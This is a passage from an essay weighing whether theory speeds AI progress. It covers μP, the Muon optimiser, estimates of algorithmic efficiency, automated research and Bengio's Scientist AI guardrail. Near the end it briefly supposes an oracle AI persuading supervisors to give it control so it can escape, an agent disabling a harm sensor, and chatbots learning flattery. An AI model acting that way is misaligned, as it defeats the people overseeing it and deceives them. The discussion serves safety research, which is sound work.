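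In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang and colleagues proposed copying hyperparameters from small models to large ones. They tested the method on models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, the size of one GPT-3 model, though the largest GPT-3 had 175 billion. Another researcher later tested it on models with up to 10 billion. These experiments supported the method before anyone could fully explain why it worked. According to *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, recent work has sought a rigorous explanation of why learning rates transfer.

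Without μP, a company would make an educated guess at the best training settings rather than run many full-sized trials, so μP saves whatever a bad guess would have cost. Suppose a full training run costs $100 million and a small version costs $100,000. Fifty trials would cost $5 million on the small version and $5 billion at full size, which no company would spend. The GPT-3 recipe suggests that a bad guess can waste as much as half the compute for a small model, but an experienced team with a large model would probably guess better.

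The original method covered only width, and the largest models also have more layers. In most of them, each layer adds its result to a running total, which grows with the number of layers unless designers scale each contribution down, for example by dividing it by the number of layers or by the square root of that number. Simon and colleagues report that large language models built in these two ways learn qualitatively different solutions, and that theorists don't yet know which of the two matters more. According to *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, nobody disputes that learning rates transfer when designers divide by the number of layers, though the layers may then learn less varied features. For other choices, researchers disagree about whether learning rates transfer.

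Since 2025, researchers have extended the approach to several dimensions at once. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) builds on CompleteP, a 2025 set of rules for width and depth, and adds rules for batch size and the length of training. It shows that developers need to adjust the best settings for a short run to keep them optimal for a long one. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) makes a related point. Recent work suggests that μP helps mainly early in training unless developers also adjust weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This is a serious limitation because the largest training runs are usually also long.

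Developers can also transfer settings from small models to large ones without a theory of width. They tune several small models, fit a curve through the best settings and extend it. Wen, Hall and colleagues fitted such a curve to twelve combinations of model size and data. For a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the settings it predicted gave a loss within 0.003 of what a full search achieved. They describe this kind of curve-fitting as common practice for large models. If it works nearly as well as μP, developers would have obtained most of μP's benefit without it, and μP brought dangerous capabilities nearer by much less than one might expect from its elegance.

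### Muon and the argument over its speed-up

The parameters of a layer form a matrix, a grid of numbers that turns the layer's inputs into its outputs. AdamW, which is Adam with a particular form of weight decay, has long been the standard optimiser for language models. It adjusts each number in the matrix separately. Muon, which Jordan and co-authors introduced in 2024, adjusts the matrix as a whole.

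Suppose the gradient of a tiny layer, averaged over recent steps, is a matrix with the rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05). Its strength is 10 in the direction where both inputs rise together, and 0.1 in the direction where one input rises as the other falls. Plain gradient descent would move the layer a hundred times as far in the strong direction as in the weak one. Adam in its simplest form keeps only the sign of each entry. All four signs are positive, so its update is a matrix of ones, which moves the layer in the strong direction and not at all in the weak one. Muon's update has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which moves the layer equally in both directions.

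In general, any matrix can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V describe directions and Σ contains the strengths, or singular values. Muon replaces M with UVᵀ, which sets all the non-zero strengths to 1. An exact calculation would be slow on a large matrix, so Muon scales M down and then repeats the step

X → aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315, usually five times. Each round changes every singular value x to ax + bx³ + cx⁵. A value of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two. Further rounds move it around between about 0.7 and 1.1, which in practice is close enough.

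Theory offers a reason for Muon's update. Steepest descent chooses, among all updates of a given size, the one that lowers the loss fastest, and the choice depends on how size is measured. If size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, the best update points along the gradient. If size is the largest single entry, the best update keeps only the signs of the gradient's entries, roughly as Adam does. Muon's update is best when size is the spectral norm, the most by which a matrix can stretch any input. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, a report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) consider this measure more reasonable than Adam's because the purpose of a weight matrix is to transform inputs.

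Muon also has practical origins. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) shows that an older optimiser, Shampoo, becomes Muon if its averaging over past steps is switched off. The steepest-descent argument explains what Muon does, but not why it should train language models faster. According to *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026), the theoretical basis for Muon's success remains "largely obscure". The paper's analysis suggests that Muon learns rare and common facts at more equal rates. It proves a large speed-up, but in a much simpler model than a real network.

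Theory and observation both helped Moonshot's team use Muon on larger models. The team proved that the typical size of Muon's changes to a weight matrix depends on the matrix's shape, which made some layers learn too slowly and others too fast, so they corrected for it. They also noticed that Muon's early lead over AdamW disappeared in long runs as some weights grew very large, so they added weight decay.

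The team then trained five models with between 399 million and 1.5 billion parameters, at roughly Chinchilla's ratio. Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about 52% of the compute. Next, the team trained Moonlight, which has 16 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for any given token. After 1.2 trillion tokens, Moonlight scored 37.2% on a programming test, compared with 29.3% for a version trained with AdamW. The two scored almost the same on MMLU, and the AdamW version scored higher on a test of difficult reasoning.

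A saving of nearly half would be large for a change to one component, and Wen, Hall and colleagues suspected that many such claims came from comparing a carefully tuned new optimiser with a poorly tuned AdamW. They tested eleven optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, trained at one to eight times Chinchilla's ratio of data to parameters. For the smaller models, they tuned each optimiser one setting at a time until no change helped. They compared only finished runs, because the ranking of two optimisers can flip as the learning rate falls towards the end of training.

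Wen, Hall and colleagues found that no optimiser they tested was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, measured by the tokens needed to reach a given loss. Muon and similar methods did best, but their speedup shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, models trained with Muon scored no better on average than those trained with AdamW on a set of practical tests. The researchers predicted by extrapolation that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters.

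Poor tuning may explain some of the gap between the two results. Liu and colleagues searched for AdamW's best settings and reused them for Muon, which if anything should have favoured AdamW. But their search covered learning rates between about 0.0006 and 0.0014, while Wen, Hall and colleagues generally found the best rates to be 0.004 to 0.008 for models of 520 million parameters. The models and batch sizes differed, so the best rates may have differed too. Muon's advantage may also shrink with scale. Moonshot's own fitted curves imply that Muon needs 51% of AdamW's compute for a run of 10 petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10^19 operations each), but 66% for a run a thousand times larger. The published exponents are rounded to three decimal places, so this extrapolation could easily be wrong.

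Several results from 2026 have changed this assessment again. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) used theory to find a way to keep more of Muon's advantage. Modern language models contain layers that rescale signals, so doubling every number in many of the weight matrices hardly changes the output, which depends almost entirely on the direction of those matrices. Small weights are therefore no better in themselves, but weight decay, which shrinks them, still helps. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that it helps by controlling how fast the direction changes, since a step of a given length changes a matrix's direction more when its weights are small.

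Their method, Hyperball, controls this directly by fixing the length of each matrix and of each update. At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon was again about 10% faster than AdamW, while Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster, and its advantage grew with longer training. It also reached a lower loss than AdamW in one comparison at 8 billion parameters, although the researchers had chosen the settings for both runs by hand. Hyperball helps with the transfer problem too. Across models with 4 to 512 layers, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball, compared with three or four for the standard versions.

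The largest tests come from NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips for AI training. Khona and colleagues trained models with up to 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active at a time, on a trillion tokens or more. Muon matched or beat AdamW on loss throughout. Its main advantage was that it still worked with very large batches, where AdamW deteriorated. Larger batches let a developer divide the work among more chips and finish sooner, but this saves time more than compute. The benchmark results were mixed. In the largest model, Muon raised the average programming score from 59.0% to 63.5% but lowered the average mathematics score from 84.0% to 80.8%. Khona and colleagues do not give an overall speed-up that can be compared with Moonshot's.

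Each Muon step also takes more arithmetic than an AdamW step, and how much this slows training depends on the software and the size of the model. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares the two on small models. Muon did better in every comparison with equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language when the researchers counted training time, because the standard version of Muon took up more than half of that time. With better software and a very large model, the slowdown almost disappears. When NVIDIA measured the training speed of Kimi K2, a large Moonshot model, Muon's extra work accounted for about 5% of the arithmetic.

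Developers almost always fine-tune a language model before releasing it. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that Muon's advantage survives fine-tuning only if the model was pretrained on a limited amount of data. Beyond a certain point, models pretrained with AdamW perform better after fine-tuning, and larger models reach that point at a lower ratio of tokens to parameters. Companies now train far past Chinchilla's ratio, so Muon may be the worse choice for some of them.

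### What the savings amount to

These savings can be converted into time. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a method that cuts the necessary compute by a factor of f is equivalent to ln(f) ÷ ln(3) years of ordinary progress. A twofold saving is then equivalent to about eight months, and a 1.1-fold saving to about one month. The method should bring dangerous capabilities forward by less than this, because physical compute is also growing and somebody else might soon have found the same method. But a developer can combine several methods, and their savings may then multiply.

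| Method | Compute saved | Months of progress | Largest test | Role of theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's split of size and data | 2.2 to 3.6 times, estimated for Gopher's budget | 9 to 14 | 70 billion parameters | Small: measurement came first, and the exponents remain unexplained |
| μP | No direct measure; depends on how badly developers would have guessed | Unknown | 10 billion parameters | Large: the theory of infinitely wide networks came first |
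| Muon | 1.1 to 1.9 times | 1 to 7 | 1.5 billion parameters for a measured saving; 72 billion for a lower loss | Mixed: theory suggested the update, but its success remains largely unexplained |
| Muon with Hyperball | 1.2 to 1.3 times | 2 to 3 | 1.2 billion parameters for a measured saving; 8 billion for a lower loss | Large: a theory of weight decay suggested the method |

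## Whether trial and error is enough to keep improving AI

The argument that understanding favours safety assumes that developers can improve AI by trial and error, and that theory adds little to what they would find anyway. The histories of μP and Muon mostly fit that assumption, but two methods are a small sample. Researchers have also tried to estimate how fast training efficiency has risen overall and which changes caused it.

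### General methods and more compute

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to work as if they will always have the same amount, so they build their own knowledge of a problem into the program. Sutton thinks this always helps in the short term, but that progress then levels off and somebody eventually overtakes them with a more general method and far more compute.

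Most computer-chess researchers had tried to exploit human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when a program that relied on massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Much the same happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, entrants who used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to entrants who used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that needed much more computation.

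Sutton was criticising reliance on knowledge of chess and vocal tracts, not knowledge of learning, so his essay isn't an argument against theory. He wants researchers to build in only general methods that can discover the rest, but somebody has to find those methods first. Hidden Markov models came out of mathematical statistics, so the approach that won in speech recognition relied on a theory of inference rather than a theory of speech. The essay supports the view that compute plus a general method will win, but it leaves open whether people need theory to find the method.

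Nguyen gives one reason why developers may not need to understand networks to keep improving them. In AI, developers can directly optimise the measure of progress. For practical and ethical reasons, medical researchers can't try a thousand variants of a treatment on patients and keep whichever scores best, but developers can do roughly that with networks.

### Estimating algorithmic progress

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually estimate it as the improvement that remains after accounting for extra compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity growth, as the part of economic growth that extra capital and labour don't explain. This remainder includes the effects of everything else the researchers left out, such as better data, so it doesn't measure ideas alone.

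Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from Hoffmann's formula for loss and let a model's size N and data D count for more the later it appeared:

N_eff = N e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are rates of progress fitted to the data. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the two rates add. If effective size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double 1.5 times a year, or once every eight months.

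Their preferred version gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, or 2.7-fold growth a year. If that trend held from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms were worth about 22,000 times as much compute, though no pair of models in the data shows a gain that large. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period. The researchers attribute 60–95% of the improvement in performance to scaling and the rest to algorithms, which is roughly what Sutton would have expected.

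A later study used benchmarks instead of loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

capability = k log(compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of a model's algorithms and data. To find k, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta had used the same recipe at several sizes, so differences in capability came from compute. The average k was 0.168. At the frontier b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family gives a fourfold gain a year and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20-fold.

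*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis from MIRI, where Soares and Barnett work, gives the fastest rates. For a level of capability that some model has already reached, it finds the models that later matched it with record-low training compute. A line fitted through those models shows how fast the compute needed is falling. Across the lines for models from 2023 to 2025, the median fall is 16-fold a year. A weighted average, with weights that the analyst chose by judgement, gives a fall of about 60-fold a year.

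| Source | What it compares | Annual gain | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss on standard texts, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmark scores at the frontier | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Cheapest model to reach a known level, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 for the coming year |

The estimates differ partly because the 2024 study covers only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, whereas MIRI's figure includes later stages, in which developers teach models to reason at length. Matching an existing model may also be easier than building the first of its kind, because a developer can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. But someone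 had to train the larger model first, so distillation helps a capability spread without making it first appear any sooner.

Statistics account for much of the rest. Anson Ho discusses the weaknesses of such estimates, including his own, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Trend lines like MIRI's are often based on a handful of models, and individual lines can imply absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that every company had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. Ho's best guess for all stages of training is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

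The faster the field progresses, the less time any one insight saves. A twofold saving equals about eight months of ordinary progress at threefold annual growth, but only 3.6 months at tenfold growth and two months at sixtyfold. If the whole field is moving that fast, a theorist who finds a twofold saving brings dangerous capabilities only slightly nearer.

### Where the gains came from

Ho's best guess is that AI algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, but he finds this hard to reconcile with the models themselves. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet the two don't look very different as algorithms.

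In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments to find the source of the gains. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced after 2017. An LSTM reads a text one piece at a time and keeps a running memory, while a Transformer relates each piece directly to others in the text.

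They began with ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time. They put an older version of a component back into a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most modern components cut compute by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested improvements made the small Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, though multiplying their separate effects would give 21.7 times. Because the savings overlap, a developer who combines several methods will probably gain less than the product of their separate gains. Even with published estimates for better data and other changes the team didn't test, the total gain stayed below 100 times, far short of 22,000.

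The team then trained both designs at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. They fitted the formula A/C^α, where C is compute, to the part of the loss that training can remove. α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times for every tenfold increase in compute. A Transformer with its newer components removed had an exponent of 0.089, so those components hardly changed how the design scales.

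Extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, these curves account for a total gain of about 3,360 times since the LSTM:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total (on a logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla's split of size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 times | 12% |

Both of the large gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 operations, all algorithmic progress may amount to only about a 20-fold gain. On this evidence, the largest developers gain far more than small ones, whereas people who fear that one good idea makes every chip more useful assume that both gain equally.

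Scale dependence also means estimates can show progress when nobody has invented anything. If developers had stopped improving the Transformer in 2018 and only trained larger ones, its measured advantage over the LSTM would have kept growing. The team calculates that a series of modern Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, appears to improve by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary Transformers.

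The extrapolation is fragile, however, because it extends results from tiny models across nearly five orders of magnitude of compute. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times, even with the measured results at 10^16 operations held fixed. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain across that range, but the LSTM's exponent may be too low, because few people have tried to find the best way to scale one.

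The experiments also leave out data, which may matter more than most changes to the algorithm. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, the newer text cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. By 2025, researchers were filtering the whole public web, for example with a classifier trained to predict which text would raise a model's scores.

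These models were also very small, and the tests were relatively easy multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may help large models less, because large models can train on a lot of poor text without harm. They also think a factor of 3.7 understates the value of the newer recipes, which mainly made it possible to use more compute. Without improvements in stability, a large run might fail before finishing.

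Nanochat, a small language model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, offers a rough check. It matches GPT-2 on a set of tests but cost about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine a factor of six from cheaper hardware, eight from better data, five from better learning algorithms, and 2.5 from software that uses the chips more fully. These are guesses by someone who admits having no experience of training language models, though the large share they assign to data is consistent with the experiments.

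### What these studies can attribute to theory

None of these studies sorts improvements by how people found them. The statistical studies relate performance only to dates and compute, so they can't separate one invention from another. Gundlach and colleagues can quantify a component's contribution, but not the contribution of the reasoning that led to it.

Other evidence suggests that theory had little to do with the largest items. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer relied mainly on translation scores. Chinchilla's correction came from measuring hundreds of training runs. Filtering text with a classifier that predicts scores is automated trial and error. Even if theorists were responsible for everything else in the Gundlach decomposition, they would have contributed a factor of 2.6 out of 3,360.

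That is good evidence that capabilities can advance by trial and error. It is weaker evidence that theory adds little, because some of theory's benefits wouldn't show up in these experiments. To compare designs fairly, Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates for each design at each of 11 model sizes. μP is meant to spare developers that kind of search, so its benefit would disappear in any comparison where researchers have already done the search. Methods that prevent large runs from failing would also show no benefit in small runs that wouldn't have failed anyway.

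The studies also can't show what would have happened without theory. A decomposition measures the size of a saving, but not how much longer it would have taken to find by trial and error.

### When test runs become expensive

Trial and error may not stay enough to improve AI, even if it has been so far, because it gets more expensive as models grow. A commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* raised this possibility. The commenter had known of only two papers in which interpretability improved language models, both from the same laboratory, but came to think that researchers might turn to it for ideas when trial and error became too expensive.

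The late discovery of Chinchilla's split is a possible example. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes the delay partly to the cost of the many large runs needed to expose the mistake. But it points out that the mistake didn't matter much until training runs became huge, and that researchers found it fairly soon afterward.

If a change saves 20% of compute at every scale, however, the saving will show up in a small model, so developers can test it for a tiny fraction of the cost of a full run. Changes whose value depends on scale are harder to test, and they account for 88% of the gains in the Gundlach decomposition. Suppose a new design is half as efficient as the current one at 10^19 operations, but its relative efficiency grows by a factor of 2.4 with every tenfold increase in compute, as the Transformer's did against the LSTM. A team that tested it only at 10^19 operations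 would reject it, even though it would be about 100 times as efficient as the current design at 10^25.

A more careful team would test the design at several small sizes and notice the trend. Gundlach and colleagues measured the difference in slope between LSTMs and Transformers in final experiments that took three days on eight older chips. So developers can also look for scale-dependent improvements by experiment if they compare curves instead of single scores. But they can't be sure that a curve from small models will continue at larger sizes.

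Nobody yet has a theory that reliably predicts the slope from the design and the data for realistic networks, but such a theory would remove much of that uncertainty. With one, developers could search for a successor to the Transformer on paper and pay for large runs only when the prediction looked good. It would save far more compute than Muon did, and we can take little reassurance about it from the past record because nothing like it has existed.

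### When AI systems run the experiments

However, automation makes trial and error easier. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its models could speed up a piece of AI training code about threefold in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic was measuring its own models, and the task is unusually well suited to automation because it is easy to check whether a program runs faster. The chip also limits how fast the code can run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that such optimisation might yield a 20-fold gain if the original code was written hastily, and perhaps a threefold gain once developers have made the easy improvements. A 52-fold gain on a test therefore doesn't mean that a company can train its next model with a fifty-second of the compute.

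Better data may be a more important target. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, observed that many past improvements in training data look like ones automated researchers could find by experiment. They could filter the text in a hundred ways, train a small model on each version and keep the version that produces the best model. If data has contributed more than algorithms, much of AI progress could come from this kind of search, even if nobody understood why one collection of text works better than another.

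Experiments still need chips, however many researchers a company automates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capabilities only if there is enough training compute to exploit them. Automated researchers might then invent far better algorithms at once, but their company would have to wait for more chips before it saw most of the benefit. The paper treats it as settled that past algorithmic progress mostly helped more at large scales. Ho is less sure. He regards the evidence for a compute bottleneck as shaky and thinks automated researchers might find ways round it. He also notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

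A shortage of chips could make theory more valuable. A laboratory might have enough compute for 1,000 test runs a month but only enough staff to prepare 200. Automated researchers would first let it carry out the other 800. After that, compute would be the limit, and more automated researchers could help only by choosing better experiments. A theory that ruled out half the candidates in advance would then be worth as much as doubling the laboratory's test compute.

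Automated researchers might well produce such theories themselves. Some theoretical work is easy to score. A program can check a formal proof, and a formula for predicting the loss of a training run can be checked against the result. An AI system could propose thousands of formulas, test them against old runs and keep those that also predict new runs, much as it would with data filters. A formula found this way might help researchers choose the next training run without explaining anything. It is harder to score an explanation of what a network has learned, or to tell whether a correct theorem about a simplified network applies to a real one, and those are the parts of theory that safety researchers most want.

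If companies automate theory in this way, a theorist who withholds an insight that would make training cheaper will delay its use only until an automated researcher finds it. For the same reason, theorists can claim less credit for insights that help safety, unless companies leave safety work out of the automated search because they have no metric for it.

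## Approximate Bayesian inference as a test case

Approximate Bayesian inference helped produce today's image generators, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, hopes to use it to stop AI agents from doing harm. Both uses rely on the same estimates of how probable each hypothesis is, so the method is a good test of whether research can help safety without helping capabilities just as much.

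### A dangerous explanation at 10%

Suppose an AI agent at a chemical plant proposes mixing two liquids in a large tank. Under hypothesis A the liquids hardly react, and under hypothesis B they react violently in large quantities. The engineers start out thinking A and B equally probable. A small test stays cool with probability 0.9 if A is true and 0.3 if B is true. They run two tests, and both stay cool. The probability of that result is 0.9² = 0.81 under A and 0.3² = 0.09 under B, so Bayes' rule gives

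P(B | tests) = (0.09 × 0.5) ÷ (0.81 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0.5) = 0.10

This is the posterior probability of B, its probability after the engineers take the data into account. The posterior is the full set of these probabilities, here 90% for A and 10% for B.

Now suppose that mixing the liquids causes an explosion with probability 0.1% if A is true and 50% if B is true, and that the plant forbids any action with a risk above 1%.

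| How the plant estimates the risk | Estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the most probable hypothesis (A) | 0.1% | Mix |
| Average over the posterior (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%) | 5.1% | Don't mix |
| Use the most alarming plausible hypothesis (B) | 50% | Don't mix |

Ordinary training tends to work like the first row. Bengio argues in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that it usually settles on one explanation that fits the data and ignores the others, because the training objective doesn't require more than that. The resulting network can be confidently wrong.

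More data doesn't always solve this. Suppose the plant's records show that a valve is open whenever the pressure is low. The open valve may lower the pressure, or a controller may open the valve when the pressure drops. Nobody can tell which by reading more records, but someone about to open the valve in an emergency needs to know.

The sum in Bayes' rule is easy to compute with two hypotheses. But a network with just 100 parameters, each limited to ten possible values, has 10^100 settings to sum over, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

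### From an impossible sum to an image generator

Variational inference replaces the sum with a search. Researchers choose a manageable family of distributions q(h) over the hypotheses and look for the one closest to the posterior. To see how they can do this without knowing the posterior, start from the definition of conditional probability. For every hypothesis h,

P(d) = P(d, h) ÷ P(h | d)

where P(d, h) = P(d | h) P(h), which is usually easy to calculate. Taking logarithms, adding and subtracting log q(h), and averaging over q gives

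log P(d) = Σ q(h) log [P(d, h) ÷ q(h)] + Σ q(h) log [q(h) ÷ P(h | d)]

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from the posterior. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are identical. The other sum therefore can't exceed log P(d). Statisticians call P(d) the evidence, so this sum is known as the evidence lower bound. Since log P(d) doesn't depend on q, any change to q that raises the bound must reduce the divergence by the same amount. A computer can therefore bring q closer to the posterior by raising the bound.

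In the chemical example P(d) is 0.45, so the bound is log 0.45 = −0.80 when q matches the posterior. If q ignores B completely, the bound falls only slightly, to log 0.405 = −0.90, even though the estimated risk drops from 5.1% to 0.1%. The opposite mistake, giving 10% to a hypothesis whose true posterior probability is one in a million, lowers the bound by about 1.06, which is ten times as much. A rough approximation of this kind is therefore more likely to leave out a real danger than to invent one, and for a safety system leaving one out is the worse error.

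In 2013, Diederik Kingma and Max Welling used this bound to train the variational autoencoder. Here the unknown quantity is a short code z that describes a picture x, and training maximises

(average of log P(x | z) over q) − (divergence of q(z | x) from P(z))

An encoder network turns each picture into a distribution q(z | x) over codes, and a decoder network turns codes back into pictures. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the codes close to a simple bell-shaped distribution, so that a developer can draw a random code from it and decode that into a new picture. One encoder handles every picture, so developers don't have to fit a separate q for each. Researchers call this amortised inference, and Bengio's safety plans also depend on it.

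Latent diffusion image generators, such as Stable Diffusion, later adopted this kind of autoencoder as a component. A diffusion model produces a picture by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time, which takes a lot of compute at full resolution. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder compresses a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, or 786,432 numbers, into a code of 16,384 numbers. The diffusion model works on this code, so it handles 48 times fewer numbers at each step.

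This is a clear case of spillover, but not a very worrying one. Latent diffusion gives the divergence term a weight of only about one millionth, so it keeps little of the Bayesian part, and other kinds of autoencoder can compress pictures too. Image generation is also not the capability that people fear most. The case shows that tools for approximating posteriors can easily be used in products, but it is weak evidence that they bring dangerous AI much nearer.

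### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio proposes using the posterior for caution. His *AI Scientists* proposed an AI modelled on an ideal scientist who reads everything and forms theories but never experiments or pursues goals. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit where he is scientific director, is now developing the idea as "Scientist AI". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in most detail.

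Its central component is a Predictor, which estimates the posterior probability of statements about the world. Before training it, the developers would rewrite most of their text as reports of what people said. "These liquids are safe to mix" would become "a forum user wrote in 2019 that these liquids are safe to mix". The Predictor would then have to model why the user wrote this, and one possible cause is that the claim is true. Users could later ask whether the liquids are safe to mix, rather than what a person would say about them. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) expects that such a system might withhold some of what it has learned but wouldn't lie.

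The training process also never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. A chatbot trained to win users' approval can learn to flatter them. The Predictor's score would depend only on how well it accounts for a fixed set of data, so training would give it no incentive to influence anyone.

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that an AI confined to answering questions can still affect the world through its answers, and might persuade its supervisors to give it more control. The paper assumes the AI has a goal of escaping. Bengio and his co-authors hope to answer this objection by training an AI that never acquires such a goal.

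Even a disinterested prediction can change what it predicts. Suppose a bank's customers will stay calm if the Predictor puts the chance of a bank run at 5%, but will panic if it puts the chance at 90%. Either forecast would be accurate if published, so accuracy can't be the basis for choosing between them. In this design, separate code called the scaffold makes such choices, and it must follow explicit criteria that people can audit.

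The scaffold also contains the guardrail, which uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it. The guardrail blocks the answer if releasing it raises the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. For example, a rise in probability from 0.1% to 1% adds about 2.3 to the log-odds. The same check can apply to actions that another AI proposes, such as mixing the liquids.

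### What the bounds guarantee

Bengio wants safety guarantees that converge to an exact upper bound on risk as developers add compute or improve their learning methods, even if they have no more data. Sampling from the posterior in the chemical example shows why this might work. If the guardrail draws ten hypotheses, there is a 35% chance that none of them is B. If it draws a hundred, the chance is about 0.003%. The extra compute makes the guardrail much less likely to miss B, though only further tests could change B's 10% probability.

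For compute to help in this way, the posterior itself has to yield a bound on the true risk. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, prove two results of this kind. Let h* be the true theory, D the data so far and x the situation together with the proposed action. After enough data,

P(harm | x, h*, D) ≤ P(harm | x, h̃, D)

where h̃ is the theory with the highest value of P(h | D) × P(harm | x, h, D). In the chemical example this value is 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 for A and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for B, so h̃ is B and the bound is 50%.

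The proof assumes that the theories form a list (possibly infinite) with no two equivalent, and that the true theory is on the list with a prior probability above zero. It also assumes that the observations are independent and come from one unchanging source. The result doesn't specify how much data is enough. An agent that learns while it acts breaks the independence assumption, because its choices affect what it sees next.

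The main bound drops that assumption. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and everything above it. If α < δ P(h*), where P(h*) is the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | x, h*, D) ≤ the highest P(harm | x, h, D) among the theories kept

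and this holds at every time and in every situation. For the two liquids P(h*) is 0.5, so a 90% guarantee (δ = 0.1) requires an α below 0.05. B has a 10% share, so the guardrail keeps it.

The bound also applies when an agent could cheat by switching off the sensor that records explosions. Until somebody does this, the data can't distinguish a theory about explosions from a theory about recorded explosions, so averaging over the two might understate the risk. With a small enough α, the guardrail probably keeps both theories, and it can block the first attempt to tamper with the sensor if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

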